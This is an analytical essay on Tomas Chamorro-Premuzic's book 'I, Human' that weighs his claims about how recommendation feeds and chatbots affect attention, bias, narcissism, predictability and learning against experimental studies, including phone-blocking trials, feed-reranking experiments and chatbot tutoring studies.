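# Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic on how AI changes human behavior and what remains uniquely human

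## Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic and the argument of "I, Human"

Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic is an organizational psychologist from Argentina who studies personality and how employers choose people. He is a professor of business psychology at University College London and at Columbia University, and he writes popular books about work and leadership. In one of them, *I, Human: AI, Automation, and the Quest to Reclaim What Makes Us Unique*, he argues that artificial intelligence is already changing how people behave, mostly for the worse, and that this deserves more attention than what machines may one day do.

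### Career and commercial ties

Most of his work outside the university has been in personality assessment, which uses tests and, more recently, data-based methods to measure people's stable traits, often to help employers predict job performance. He was chief executive of Hogan Assessment Systems, which sells such tests for hiring and training. In 2018 he joined the staffing company ManpowerGroup, where he became chief innovation officer. He also co-founded Deeper Signals, which sells assessments to companies, and MyTrudy, which offers them to job seekers. In a press release of November 10, Russell Reynolds Associates (2025), a leadership advisory firm, named him its first chief science officer. Profiles that still place him at ManpowerGroup are out of date. He had helped create Russell Reynolds's in-house leadership model while he was at Hogan.

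He has spent well over a decade leading, founding or working for businesses that sell assessment and recruitment. This doesn't refute what he says about social media, but it seems at odds with the book. According to the biography accompanying Russell Reynolds Associates' *The Truth About Talent, AI, and Why Some Leaders Get It Wrong* (2026), his commercial work focuses on tools that help organizations predict performance, while *I, Human* is in large part a complaint about what happens to people when companies profit from predicting their behavior. The two can be reconciled, because predicting who will do a job well is a different business from predicting who will keep scrolling, and he supports AI in hiring because he thinks it can find people whom managers overlook. But he has a financial interest in promoting AI in hiring and no obvious one in criticizing social media.

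### What "AI" means in the book

Harvard Business Review Press published *I, Human* in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the book is mostly about forms of AI older than generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. In McKinsey's *In the 'age of AI,' what does it mean to be smart?*, Chamorro-Premuzic explained that he wrote most of it at the height of the pandemic. He recalled in CTech's *There is probably an 80% consensus that free will is actually overrated* that he was already under contract for a new book when he noticed how much he was interacting with AI and how little with other people.

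The AI he was interacting with was mainly the recommendation algorithm, software that predicts what a person will click, watch or buy and chooses what to show them accordingly. In a spring 2023 interview for the World Economic Forum's podcast, he said that most people had encountered AI over the previous ten years through platforms that use such algorithms, and had handed over to them many decisions about films, music, partners, holidays and purchases.

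Such a system runs in a loop. The platform records what a person clicks, likes, shares or skips, and how long they watch. A model trained on that record, and on the records of many other users, estimates how likely the person is to respond to each item the platform could show next. The platform ranks the items and shows the highest-scoring ones. On a service funded by advertising, those are roughly the items that will hold attention longest. The platform then adds the person's response to the record, which changes the next round of estimates.

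A made-up example shows how this can narrow things. Suppose a streaming service puts the chance that a certain viewer will play a thriller at 30 percent, and a documentary at 10 percent. It fills the screen with thrillers. The viewer, who would have played the odd documentary, plays thrillers, because thrillers are what is there. The record now holds more of them, and the estimate for documentaries may drop to 5 percent although the viewer's taste has not changed at all. (Engineers know about this problem, and often mix in a few unlikely items to test for other tastes.)

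Chamorro-Premuzic thinks AI's predictions about people are improving both because the models are getting better at describing people and because people are getting simpler to describe. The Irish Times' *Self-awareness a key differentiator in a world of advancing AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that every spontaneous reaction to AI sharpens its predictions while "making our species more formulaic." He also sees a commercial motive for this, telling the World Economic Forum that companies that sell predictions to investors and marketers do better if people keep to a small range of behavior, much as a friend with fixed habits is the easiest one to buy a birthday present for. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *You Must Become an Algorithmic Problem* independently makes the same point, that a more predictable consumer brings a higher return on advertising.

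An incentive doesn't guarantee a result, and Chamorro-Premuzic himself thinks the market has overestimated how well these systems model people. Spotify can predict a listener's music and Netflix a viewer's films, he said in People Matters' *Should we worry about AI...or about humans?*, but each works within its own narrow range, and someone would have to combine all the separate models to come close to describing a whole person. By that account, a listener could be perfectly predictable on Spotify and surprising everywhere else, a much milder outcome than the one in the book.

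### Six tendencies

Leavy (2023), in *Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic*, an interview for the journal *Strategy & Leadership*, counts six harmful human tendencies that AI may amplify. The six middle chapters of Chamorro-Premuzic's *I, Human* (2023) take one each, and IEDP's *Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic reveals how AI is changing the way we live*, a summary for people in executive education, lists them in the same order:

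- Distraction. Attention is finite, and ever more companies and devices compete for it, so each person has less left for anything that needs concentration.
- Impatience. Life online rewards a quick response over a correct one, and people come to rely on fast, intuitive judgment even where they have no expertise to back it.
- Bias. Feeds supply material that agrees with what a user already thinks and filter out the rest. This is the one chapter with a substantial upside, since he believes that well-designed systems can also reduce bias.
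- Narcissism. In personality research this is a trait of self-importance and need for admiration on which everyone scores somewhere, not a diagnosis. Likes and followers reward self-display that would make a person insufferable in an office.
- Predictability. People who let software choose for them settle into repetitive habits.
- Loss of curiosity. When answers arrive instantly, people stop asking why.

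The number should not carry much weight. The publisher's description of the book has seven adjectives, adding "selfish" and "entitled" and leaving curiosity out.

### Amplifying and causing

He thinks AI amplifies these vices but did not create them. He told the World Economic Forum that people were already narcissistic and that the platforms are gasoline on the fire. In a Forbes column, he wrote more generally that nobody should blame AI for their own lack of focus, biases or ego, and that the main risk is that it makes such failings worse.

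It would make them worse partly through the loop, which gives people more of what they already like, and partly through habit. In *Hitting the Books* (2023), an excerpt from the chapter on patience that Engadget printed, he describes going home to Argentina after a year in London and having his childhood friends ask why he was in such a hurry. Fifteen years later he felt the same mismatch on returning to London from New York, and he adds that New Yorkers seem slow by Hong Kong standards. People adapt to the pace around them, and he doesn't object to that in itself. He gives several cases where impatience helps, such as asking for a promotion instead of waiting for one. He objects when an environment rewards one adaptation so heavily that the habit becomes fixed and the person can no longer do the opposite when the situation calls for it. He calls the result an exaggerated version of oneself.

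According to The Irish Times, Chamorro-Premuzic thinks the link between narcissism and social media runs both ways: narcissists use social media more, and using it tends to make them more narcissistic. This claim is more careful than "social media makes people narcissists," and harder to test. A survey that finds the two together cannot separate the two directions. Separating them requires studies that follow the same people over time or change what some of them see.

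Chamorro-Premuzic is not always careful about causation. In the same answer, he denied that platforms had made people narcissistic but said that AI "has made us" more distracted, impulsive and biased. A causal claim is hard to avoid in the case of predictability, because he argues that companies push people to be more predictable for commercial reasons.

The distinction matters most for what he thinks should be done. If human appetite drives the problem, redesigning the feed will not help much. In the Forbes column he imagines a service that deliberately offers songs, films, news and dates that don't match a user's preferences, to broaden the user's mind. He predicts that such platforms would collapse as users left for apps that give them what they want. That is a guess about an extreme case (a feed could widen its range a little without ignoring taste altogether), but it explains why the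 book's remedies are personal. Geraldine Magnier, co-founder of the Dublin data firm Idiro Analytics, told The Irish Times that she shared his wish for more self-awareness, but she also pointed to regulation that had not caught up with the technology. She was less worried than he is about narcissism, because she thought the Irish had traditionally played down their talents and a little more self-regard might do them good.

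### The call to be less predictable

The book ends with a chapter called "How to Be Human." Chamorro-Premuzic wants readers to cultivate intellectual curiosity, the desire to understand things in depth, which he calls learnability. He also wants them to cultivate emotional intelligence (EQ), the ability to recognize, understand and manage emotions in oneself and others, and to become more than an algorithm can predict. For example, a passage that one reader copied onto the book's Goodreads page recommends watching films Netflix would never expect and connecting with people LinkedIn would never suggest.

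Another reader there raised what seems the right objection: a person could simply use their own judgment, whether or not the outcome surprises a machine. Unpredictability and freedom are different things. Someone who picks films by tossing a coin is hard to predict but isn't exercising any choice worth having, and a friend who always keeps promises is no less free for being predictable. Chamorro-Premuzic has good reason to dislike decisions that nobody really made, such as when a film starts because it was first on the screen. But surprising the algorithm is at best a rough sign that someone has stopped to think. It also takes time. He cheerfully admitted to CTech that he ignores Netflix's suggestions and spends two hours looking for something better, and by the time he finds it he has to go to bed.

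### Between the enthusiasts and the doomsayers

Chamorro-Premuzic likes to place himself in the middle, an attitude he called "radical nuance" at a 2023 conference covered in People Matters' *Staying human in an AI age*. In practice, this means he disagrees with several camps.

He responds to people who fear technology itself by pointing to a long line of false alarms. Socrates thought writing would ruin memory, and critics of the first newspapers expected them to end social gatherings because nobody would have gossip left to exchange. But he told McKinsey that people who worried in the 1950s that television would displace more intellectual pursuits were not wrong, because reading did decline. He also complains of a double standard in which one crash by a self-driving car horrifies the public, while human drivers kill about 1.3 million people a year.

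Chamorro-Premuzic argues against the enthusiasts by distinguishing what a tool allows from what people do with it. Anyone with a smartphone and an internet connection can find out more than the cleverest person of 1960 could. But he sees little sign, in what people do with their phones on an ordinary day, that having one has made them more curious or creative.

Mass unemployment worries him less. He wrote in Forbes that AI mostly replaces tasks within jobs and creates new jobs faster than it removes old ones. But the new jobs go to other people, because the manager of a shop that closes cannot simply become a cybersecurity analyst. When the World Economic Forum's interviewer raised a new forecast that AI would affect 300 million jobs, he said such predictions are usually sensationalist and that nobody has data on the future. That objection also applies to his own optimism about job creation,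 which he bases on earlier technological revolutions.

The book opens with warnings about superintelligent AI from Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, but soon moves on. In interviews, Chamorro-Premuzic tends to set aside fears of a machine takeover rather than answer them, preferring to discuss what AI has already done to people. That is a fair choice of subject, but it gives no reason to dismiss the larger danger, and a person could worry about both.

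### Reception

Press reviews were mostly favorable. Publishers Weekly called the book astute and shrewd and praised its prose, but noted that it sometimes wanders away from AI, for instance into a celebration of humility. The engineering magazine of the IET, the British engineers' institution, described it as a book about people that "isn't really about technology at all." Irish Tech News agreed with the argument but wondered whether it had come too late for anyone to act on, and found the book a little depressing. The endorsements on the Barnes & Noble page are warmer, and include a line from the Financial Times commending the book for not trying to predict the future.

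The sharper criticism comes from ordinary readers. The book's 303 ratings on Goodreads average about 3.4 out of five, and the most common rating is three stars. These opinions are self-selected, and some are little more than insults, but several complaints recur. Some readers said the book makes assertions without enough evidence; one noticed that the statement that free will is an illusion has no footnote, although the book has about 16 pages of notes. Others had read the same points in earlier books about social media. One brought up Chamorro-Premuzic's involvement with companies that use AI.

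The most serious complaint is that he treats older technology as AI. One reader objected that the book blames AI for the effects of phones, television and video games, and another that it treats the internet and social media use as the same thing. They have a point. A buzzing phone is distracting whether or not a model chose the message, and people can compete for likes on a feed that shows posts in chronological order. To show that the recommendation algorithm is responsible, a researcher has to compare people who see its recommendations with similar people who use the same platform without them.

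## Do feeds make people more distracted, biased, narcissistic and predictable?

Few of the figures Chamorro-Premuzic quotes come from that kind of comparison. His favorite is an estimate of what digital distraction costs the US economy. In The People Space's *Lost in the Machine*, a podcast interview from about two years after ChatGPT appeared, he called AI a "weapon of mass distraction" and put that cost at $650 billion a year, about 15 times the cost of absenteeism, staff turnover and wellness.

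### The $650 billion

The number is older than most of the feeds he blames, and it almost certainly goes back to Basex, a New York research firm that advised companies on information technology. In *The Cost of Not Paying Attention*, Spira and Feintuch (2005) put the annual US cost of interruptions by email, phone, pager, instant message and the web at $588 billion. According to eWeek, a technology magazine, a later Basex report calculated that interruptions take up 28 percent of a knowledge worker's day, or 28 billion hours a year across the country, and valued each hour at $21.

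Basex then raised the total to $650 billion. CBS News' *'Too Much Information' Costs $650 Billion Annually* ties that sum to email, text messages and instant messages in 2006, the year before the iPhone went on sale. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, Basex used surveys and interviews and counted both interruptions and the time needed to recover from them. The magazine's writer advised skepticism about a sum equal to 5 percent of the economy.

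A website called Learn Stuff later published an infographic that put the cost of time wasted on social media at $650 billion, apparently borrowing the Basex total. Plugged In repeated the infographic's estimate for individuals, $4,452 a year for every employee who uses social media. Dividing the total by that estimate gives 146 million people, which is roughly everyone in the United States who had a job, including those who didn't use social media. A columnist in CBS News' *Does social media really kill productivity?* doubted that the economy would grow by nearly that much if people stopped checking Facebook at work. The World Economic Forum's *The modern workplace is hopelessly distracting* (2019) still repeated the $650 billion figure, crediting it at third hand to The Economist.

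Chamorro-Premuzic is most likely quoting a twenty-year-old estimate about email and phone calls when he uses the $650 billion figure to show what AI does to attention. Distraction may cost more or less than that today, and we can't tell which from this estimate.

In Thoman's podcast interview *How AI is Rewiring and Rotting our Brains*, he also argued that productivity improved between 2000 and 2008 and then stagnated as social media rose, because people spent the time they saved on other digital distractions. The timing fits, but the financial crisis also happened in 2008, and a single national trend cannot separate its effects from those of social media.

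### The 15-to-25-minute reset

Chamorro-Premuzic told the World Economic Forum that people who interrupt a task to answer a message need about 15 to 25 minutes to regain the same level of focus. He cited "recent studies" without naming them. The most likely source is the work of Gloria Mark, who studies attention at the University of California, Irvine, but her work didn't measure how long people take to regain their focus.

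For *No Task Left Behind?*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) followed 24 analysts, developers and managers at an outsourcing company for three days each, timing everything they did to the second. The workers returned to 77 percent of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds, and worked on about two other things in between. In Gallup's *Too Many Interruptions at Work?*, Mark gives the better-known figure of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, from observing 36 people. She also describes this figure as the time before people resumed the interrupted work.

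Suppose an analyst is writing a report at 10:00 when a colleague calls about a budget. She fixes the budget, answers two emails and reopens the report at 10:25. Mark's method records a gap of 25 minutes, though she spent most of it on ordinary work. It doesn't measure how long she then takes to concentrate fully again. The average gap is also longer than the typical one. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the mean, and since no gap can be shorter than zero, a few very long ones must have pulled the average up.

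Others make the same claim as Chamorro-Premuzic. Even *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, a news item from Mark's own university, UC Irvine, says that people take over 23 minutes to "fully regain focus."

Some of the workers said interruptions made them forget what they had been doing, and one sometimes repeated tests he had already run. But a later experiment makes a fixed 15-minute penalty hard to believe. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, mostly German students, answered batches of office emails while a pretend supervisor interrupted them about every two minutes. Excluding the time spent on the interruptions, they finished a batch in about 20.5 minutes, compared with 22.8 minutes when undisturbed, and made no more errors. However, they wrote slightly shorter emails, and their stress rose from about 7 to above 9 on a 20-point scale.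 The task was only 20 minutes of simple emails, so it's quite possible that interruptions disrupt harder work more, such as writing a client proposal.

Mark's more recent measurements support Chamorro-Premuzic's case better. Schelenz, writing for the University of California's newsroom, reports that the time people stay on one screen fell from two and a half minutes, when Mark began measuring over 20 years ago, to 47 seconds. This is a big change in the direction he describes, but the measurements don't identify a cause, and some of the switching may come from jobs that now involve more windows.

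### Taking the internet off the phone

The best causal evidence on distraction comes from a randomized trial. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada, who agreed to let an app block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a laptop. One group started the block immediately, while the other served as the comparison for two weeks before starting its own.

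The researchers tested attention with a five-minute task in which participants press a key when a picture shows a city and hold back when it shows a mountain. Nine in ten pictures show cities, so people whose minds wander tend to keep pressing. Accuracy improved in both groups during the block, but not in the second group while it waited. The pooled average improvement was 0.23 of the standard deviation of people's individual changes, which is small by the usual conventions. The researchers compare it to being ten years younger, or to a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and people with ADHD. Mental health improved more, by 0.56.

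This supports Chamorro-Premuzic on an important point. Constant access seems to make attention worse, and the damage is at least partly reversible within two weeks. The size of the effect is less certain. Only about a quarter of the participants kept the block running for at least ten of the 14 days, and 83 percent had said at the start that they were fairly or very motivated to cut their phone use. The low compliance probably shrank the measured effect, since the main analysis also counts people who didn't comply. Expectations also affected what people reported. Members of the second group reported fewer lapses of attention while they were still waiting, before their phones were blocked. They did no better on the picture task, so that test deserves more trust than people's own reports.

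The trial cannot isolate the effect of the recommendation algorithm, because the block removed feeds along with email, games, maps, news and web searches. Daily phone use in the first group fell from 314 minutes to 161, and any part of that reduction could have made the difference. Castelo and colleagues tested whether more sleep, more time offline, more social contact or better self-control explained the gain in attention, and none of them did. Other research suggests that a phone may distract people even when they aren't looking at a feed. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* (2025) describes some experiments in which a phone lying nearby weakened memory and attention, and others that found no effect.

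### Impatience

Chamorro-Premuzic's case that life online leads to snap judgments is weaker. As evidence of careless reading, he cites in the Engadget excerpt an estimate that the top 10 percent of online rumors account for up to 36 percent of retweets. This shows that some rumors spread much further than others, as some songs and books do, but not how long people thought before sharing them or whether people took longer before there were feeds.

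He also notes that television and video games seem to encourage similar impulsiveness, which makes his mechanism more plausible and the role of AI less special. The closest thing to a test is again the phone trial, in which people reported clearly better self-control during the block (an effect of 0.66). But they were rating themselves, in a study they knew was about smartphones and well-being. A proper test would offer people real choices between a small reward now and a larger one later, before and after a change to their feeds.

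Chamorro-Premuzic is more cautious about the brain than the podcast's title suggests. When Thoman asked what all the time we spend online does to it, he answered that nobody knows yet, and that people who predict ruined brains don't have much evidence.

### Bias

Chamorro-Premuzic makes two claims about bias that are in tension. He told People Matters that algorithms "suppress any information" at odds with what users think, as if users worked in an office where everybody agreed with them, and he warned in The People Space of "intellectual radicalization." But he also told Thoman that "the bias is in the human brain," arguing that users would abandon any platform that broadened their minds. Changing the feed should change people if the feed radicalizes them, but it should make little difference if the bias is all in the brain.

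*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment run with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election. For three months, the researchers replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for a random selection of consenting users. Each platform had more than 20,000 participants. On Facebook, people with the chronological feed saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so the ranking had been narrowing what they saw. They also saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. Their opinions on issues, feelings about the other party and political knowledge did not change significantly.

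A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced what about 23,000 users saw from politically like-minded sources by roughly a third. Again, attitudes did not measurably change. The typical user got about half of their content from like-minded sources and about 15 percent from the other side, so feeds were lopsided but far from suppressing everything a user might disagree with.

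These results seem to support his claim that "the bias is in the human brain." People with the chronological feed also spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, which is a mild version of the exodus he predicts. But three months is a short time for people who had already used ranked feeds for years, and the experiment took place during an election campaign, when people are less open to changing their minds.

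Newer experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave 1,256 volunteers a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and the extension moved them down for some people and up for others. Seeing fewer of these posts made people warmer toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. Two points is a small change, but the researchers equate it to about three years of change in the US population.

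Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest why the 2020 experiments may have found no effect. In 2023 they assigned about 5,000 active US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made users' opinions on several current issues more conservative, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after moving to the chronological feed. If this happens on other platforms too, the 2020 experiments show little about what the algorithms had already done, because they only switched them off.

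Neither experiment on X found quite the harm he describes, a feed that flatters people by telling them they are right. The experiments found hostile posts about opponents and a feed that favors one side's activists. He came closer to these findings when he remarked in passing to Thoman that YouTube sometimes recommends things "you will love to hate." Since reordering the feed changed how people felt within days, the bias can't be only in the brain.

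### Narcissism

Chamorro-Premuzic attributes the narcissism to easily won praise. If someone posts what their cat had for breakfast and gets 15 likes, they will post something similar tomorrow, and hardly anyone will reply that it was boring, because that would be rude. Users therefore become more confident without becoming more competent. When he spoke to The People Space, he cited "the data" and mentioned rising entitlement, but did not say which data he meant.

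The largest collection of data suggests that narcissism has fallen. *A Farewell to the Narcissism Epidemic?* (Oberleiter, Stickel and Pietschnig, 2024) pooled scores on the standard questionnaire, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, from 546,225 people in 55 countries between 1982 and 2023. The questionnaire usually has 40 items, each a choice between two statements. Among US students, whose supposed rise in narcissism started the talk of an epidemic, the average score fell by about 0.05 points a year, or roughly two points out of 40 over the period. The worldwide fall was steeper, partly because later studies included more people from Asia and Europe, where scores are lower.

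The timing also fits poorly with his claim. Oberleiter and colleagues found that narcissism among US students was nearly flat until 2017 and then declined, in years when social media was widespread. The clinical disorder does not seem to have become more common either. *Narcissistic Personality Disorder*, a 2026 review, describes its prevalence as stable from the 1980s through 2020.

Scores on the parts of the questionnaire that measure entitlement and willingness to exploit others rose slightly, by about 0.02 points a year, which gives Chamorro-Premuzic some support. But only about 75 of the 1,621 samples reported these parts separately, and Oberleiter and colleagues don't put much weight on them. Exhibitionism, which is closer to what likes are supposed to reward, showed no significant change.

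A falling average counts against the idea that people in general have become more narcissistic, but it does not rule out harm to some of them. Suppose one person in ten uses social media heavily and gains three points on the questionnaire, while the other nine each lose a third of a point for unrelated reasons. The average would not change. Scores might also have fallen further without likes. But social media could also make people less narcissistic, because some psychologists think that seeing other people's idealized lives every day deflates the ego.

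His claim may hold up better if it is about behavior rather than personality. A person of average vanity can post many selfies if the platform rewards them and everyone else is doing it. That wouldn't show up in the questionnaire scores, and the colleague in his office example would be just as annoying. But a claim about how people behave on a platform gives no reason to think they behave the same way off it.

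### Predictability

Chamorro-Premuzic's example of predictability partly undermines the conclusion he draws from it, that humans have become more like machines. He told Thoman that AI uses a "trick" of showing people only two or three things and hiding a hundred others, which makes their choices much easier to predict because a random guess among three options is already right 33 percent of the time. Limiting the options would have this effect even if people hadn't changed.

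A service that knows nothing about its customers and guesses at random which film a viewer will pick is right one time in a hundred if the menu lists a hundred films, and one time in three if it lists three. It can therefore improve its predictions by shortening the menu.

A service that knows a little about a viewer's taste does even better. Suppose that, given a hundred films, she would choose her favorite 10 percent of the time and each of the others about 0.9 percent of the time. A service that always predicts the favorite is right 10 percent of the time. If it shows her only the favorite and two others, and her relative liking for the three stays the same, she picks the favorite with probability 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.009 + 0.009), or about 85 percent. The prediction is now usually right, though her taste hasn't changed. Relative to blind guessing, however, the service's accuracy has fallen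 from ten times the 1 percent baseline to about two and a half times the 33 percent baseline.

So a platform's rising accuracy isn't, by itself, evidence that its users are becoming more repetitive. The platform could also be offering fewer options or using a better model. To test whether people have changed, a researcher would have to keep the number of options and the model constant, for example by showing comparable groups of users in different years the same number of randomly chosen options and using the same model to predict their choices. Streaming services may already have some of the data, from the unlikely films they mix into their recommendations.

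An experiment would be better. A service could give some users ranked recommendations for a year and others a plain catalog, then offer everyone the same hundred films. If the first group chose from a narrower range, the recommendations would have changed their taste, as Chamorro-Premuzic believes. If both groups chose equally widely, the recommendations would only have limited what they saw, and showing them more films would be enough to undo the effect. He has described the mechanism in many interviews but has not offered such a comparison in them.

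## Chatbots, thinking and the abilities he says remain human

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Chamorro-Premuzic extended his argument from feeds, which take over small choices such as which film to watch, to chatbots, which can take over thinking itself. In spring 2023, he told the World Economic Forum that ChatGPT is "the intellectual equivalent of fast food," meaning quick, cheap and not very nourishing. He also said that "I think, therefore I am" no longer describes what it means to be human, because people can outsource most of their thinking to machines.

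This isn't quite fair to Descartes, who used the fact that he was thinking to prove that he existed. Someone who has ChatGPT write a report still exists and is thinking about something. Chatbots do threaten another of Descartes's claims, that no machine could ever use words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can.

Chamorro-Premuzic's fast-food comparison has a hopeful side. He pointed out that fast food also led to the farm-to-table movement and didn't reduce demand for Michelin-starred chefs, and he trusted people to regulate themselves. He was gloomier in a July 2025 Fast Company column, *Will AI make thinking extinct?* He argued that people avoid thinking when they can because it uses a lot of energy. Bodies suited to hunting and gathering have adapted to sitting down, he wrote, and minds may adapt similarly until thinking becomes optional. He recommends treating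 thinking as a discipline.

Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task, such as remembering or reasoning, to a tool. People did it with calculators and satellite navigation long before chatbots. Researchers can test whether offloading weakens thinking by letting people practice with AI and then measuring how well they perform without it.

### Learning with a chatbot

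Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 high school mathematics students in Turkey in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Fan (2026) summarizes the main results in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of such studies. Students who practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on an exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did 127 percent better in practice and about as well on the exam as students who had never had AI. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the improvement in practice didn't lead to a detectable gain in learning.

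Using a chatbot may have some effect within 15 minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people online a series of fraction problems. They gave some participants GPT-5 in a sidebar, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57 percent of those three, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone.

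That gap was probably inflated because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with a chatbot, since weak participants could get the answers from it. For the second experiment, they recruited 667 people and screened them before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71 percent versus 77 percent. People who had used the chatbot also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

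Most of the chatbot group (61 percent) said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. This doesn't show that asking for hints is harmless, because those who did so may have been better at fractions, or more motivated, to begin with. That was probably true of the people who had a chatbot and didn't use it. They solved 89 percent, far more than the group that never had one, and leaving the chatbot unused can't have improved their skill with fractions.

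Students can also learn more with a chatbot than without one. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates, only some of whom could use AI, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those with access to AI scored about 63.5 percent and the others 56.3 percent. A week later they still led by 53.9 percent to 50.0, and they wrote better essays unaided. The advantage in essay quality disappeared for students who had used AI to do the work for them, but they made up only 9 percent of the AI users, perhaps seven people.

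Time may explain the different results. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time, and the students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, a student who saves 20 minutes can stop working.

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) found signs of that in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by manipulating a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by about 27 percent relative to graph problems. Students also sped up on word problems in placement tests, but only when unsupervised.

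On supervised questions that tested what students had retained, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by an estimated 25 percent relative to graph problems. That would lower a 70 percent chance of answering correctly to about 64 percent. The fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent, and the records don't show which students used AI. But the odds rose on unsupervised tests, which is hard to explain without AI use.

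The wider literature is growing quickly, and much of it is poor. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), published in November, counted 52 studies that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in its March edition. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work, but neither use helped consistently, according to *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), an Education Week report on the review. More confident summaries deserve suspicion. An audit of studies that combined earlier research on AI in education found serious flaws in them, though all had reported positive results (Barshay, 2026, *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*). Still, in *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), the economist David Deming, who had argued in January that AI makes it too tempting to take the easy way out, explains that he became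 somewhat more optimistic after reading more than 75 studies.

The fast-food comparison fails here because a burger has the same calories however someone eats it, while the same chatbot can explain carbon capture to one student and write the essay for another. Self-regulation may also depend on having a reason to make the effort. Liu's participants earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong, and most asked the AI for answers. The students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment earned more if they did well, and most of those who used AI worked with it instead of having it write the essay. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

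### Skills and general ability

Someone who relies on AI might never learn a skill, might lose a skill already learned, or might become less able to think in general. Chamorro-Premuzic tends not to distinguish between these effects. When he asked the World Economic Forum's interviewer whether intelligence was becoming a dormant muscle, he was suggesting a loss of general ability, the effect with the least evidence.

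The evidence is strongest for people failing to learn a skill in the first place, and it isn't limited to students. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers had to learn something new, some of them with AI. Those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later test without it, and they hadn't finished the work significantly faster.

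The best-known example of skill loss linked to AI comes from doctors who examine the colon for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors found adenomas in about 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool. In the next three months, they found adenomas in only 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without the tool. The fall is worrying, but the two periods involved different patients, and something else may also have changed.

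Cash and colleagues are less worried about basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention. They cite research showing that brain training makes people better at the task they practice and at very little else. If training hardly changes these abilities, they argue, offloading may not change them much either.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. Abilities that don't respond to extra training might still suffer from neglect, just as extra food won't make a well-fed child taller but starvation will stunt a child's growth. Cash and colleagues note that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and they leave open what years of offloading might do, especially in early childhood. In the phone trial by Castelo and colleagues, sustained attention improved after two weeks without mobile internet, although people may have been using the attention they already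 had. Nobody has yet followed chatbot users for long enough to know whether offloading weakens these abilities.

### Sameness

Chamorro-Premuzic also worries that AI makes people predictable and boring. When he discusses feeds, he means people's choices, but with chatbots the worry extends to their writing, where experiments have produced conflicting results. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read up on a topic using either Google or an AI, then wrote advice to a friend without help from either. The advice from people who had used AI was shorter, less distinctive and less helpful.

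However, Contractor and Reyes found that essays by students with access to AI were no more alike than essays by students without it, even though some had clearly let the chatbot write for them. All the students working on a topic had the same introductory reading, which may already have made their essays fairly similar. They could also consult Wikipedia and other sources. An AI summary is probably more likely to make people sound the same when it is the only thing they read.

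### Artificial certainty

In *At the top of the game*, an article for China Daily, Chamorro-Premuzic (2026) warns of "artificial certainty," the confident, coherent tone AI answers have even when they are wrong. He thinks people are more likely to trust AI too much than too little.

People often use tone to judge one another, and a colleague's hesitation signals that the listener should check. If a chatbot sounds equally sure about everything, its tone gives no such signal, so the user has to know the subject or look it up. This shows only that over-trust is easy, and Chamorro-Premuzic cites no evidence on how common it is. Users do notice some errors. TIME (2026) reports that in an Anthropic study drawing on more than 80,000 responses, nearly half of the lawyers mentioned running into AI's unreliability themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of benefits for their decisions.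 They may trust AI too much, or they may have learned when to check it. A researcher could test this by giving people right and wrong answers in the same tone and counting how many of each they accept.

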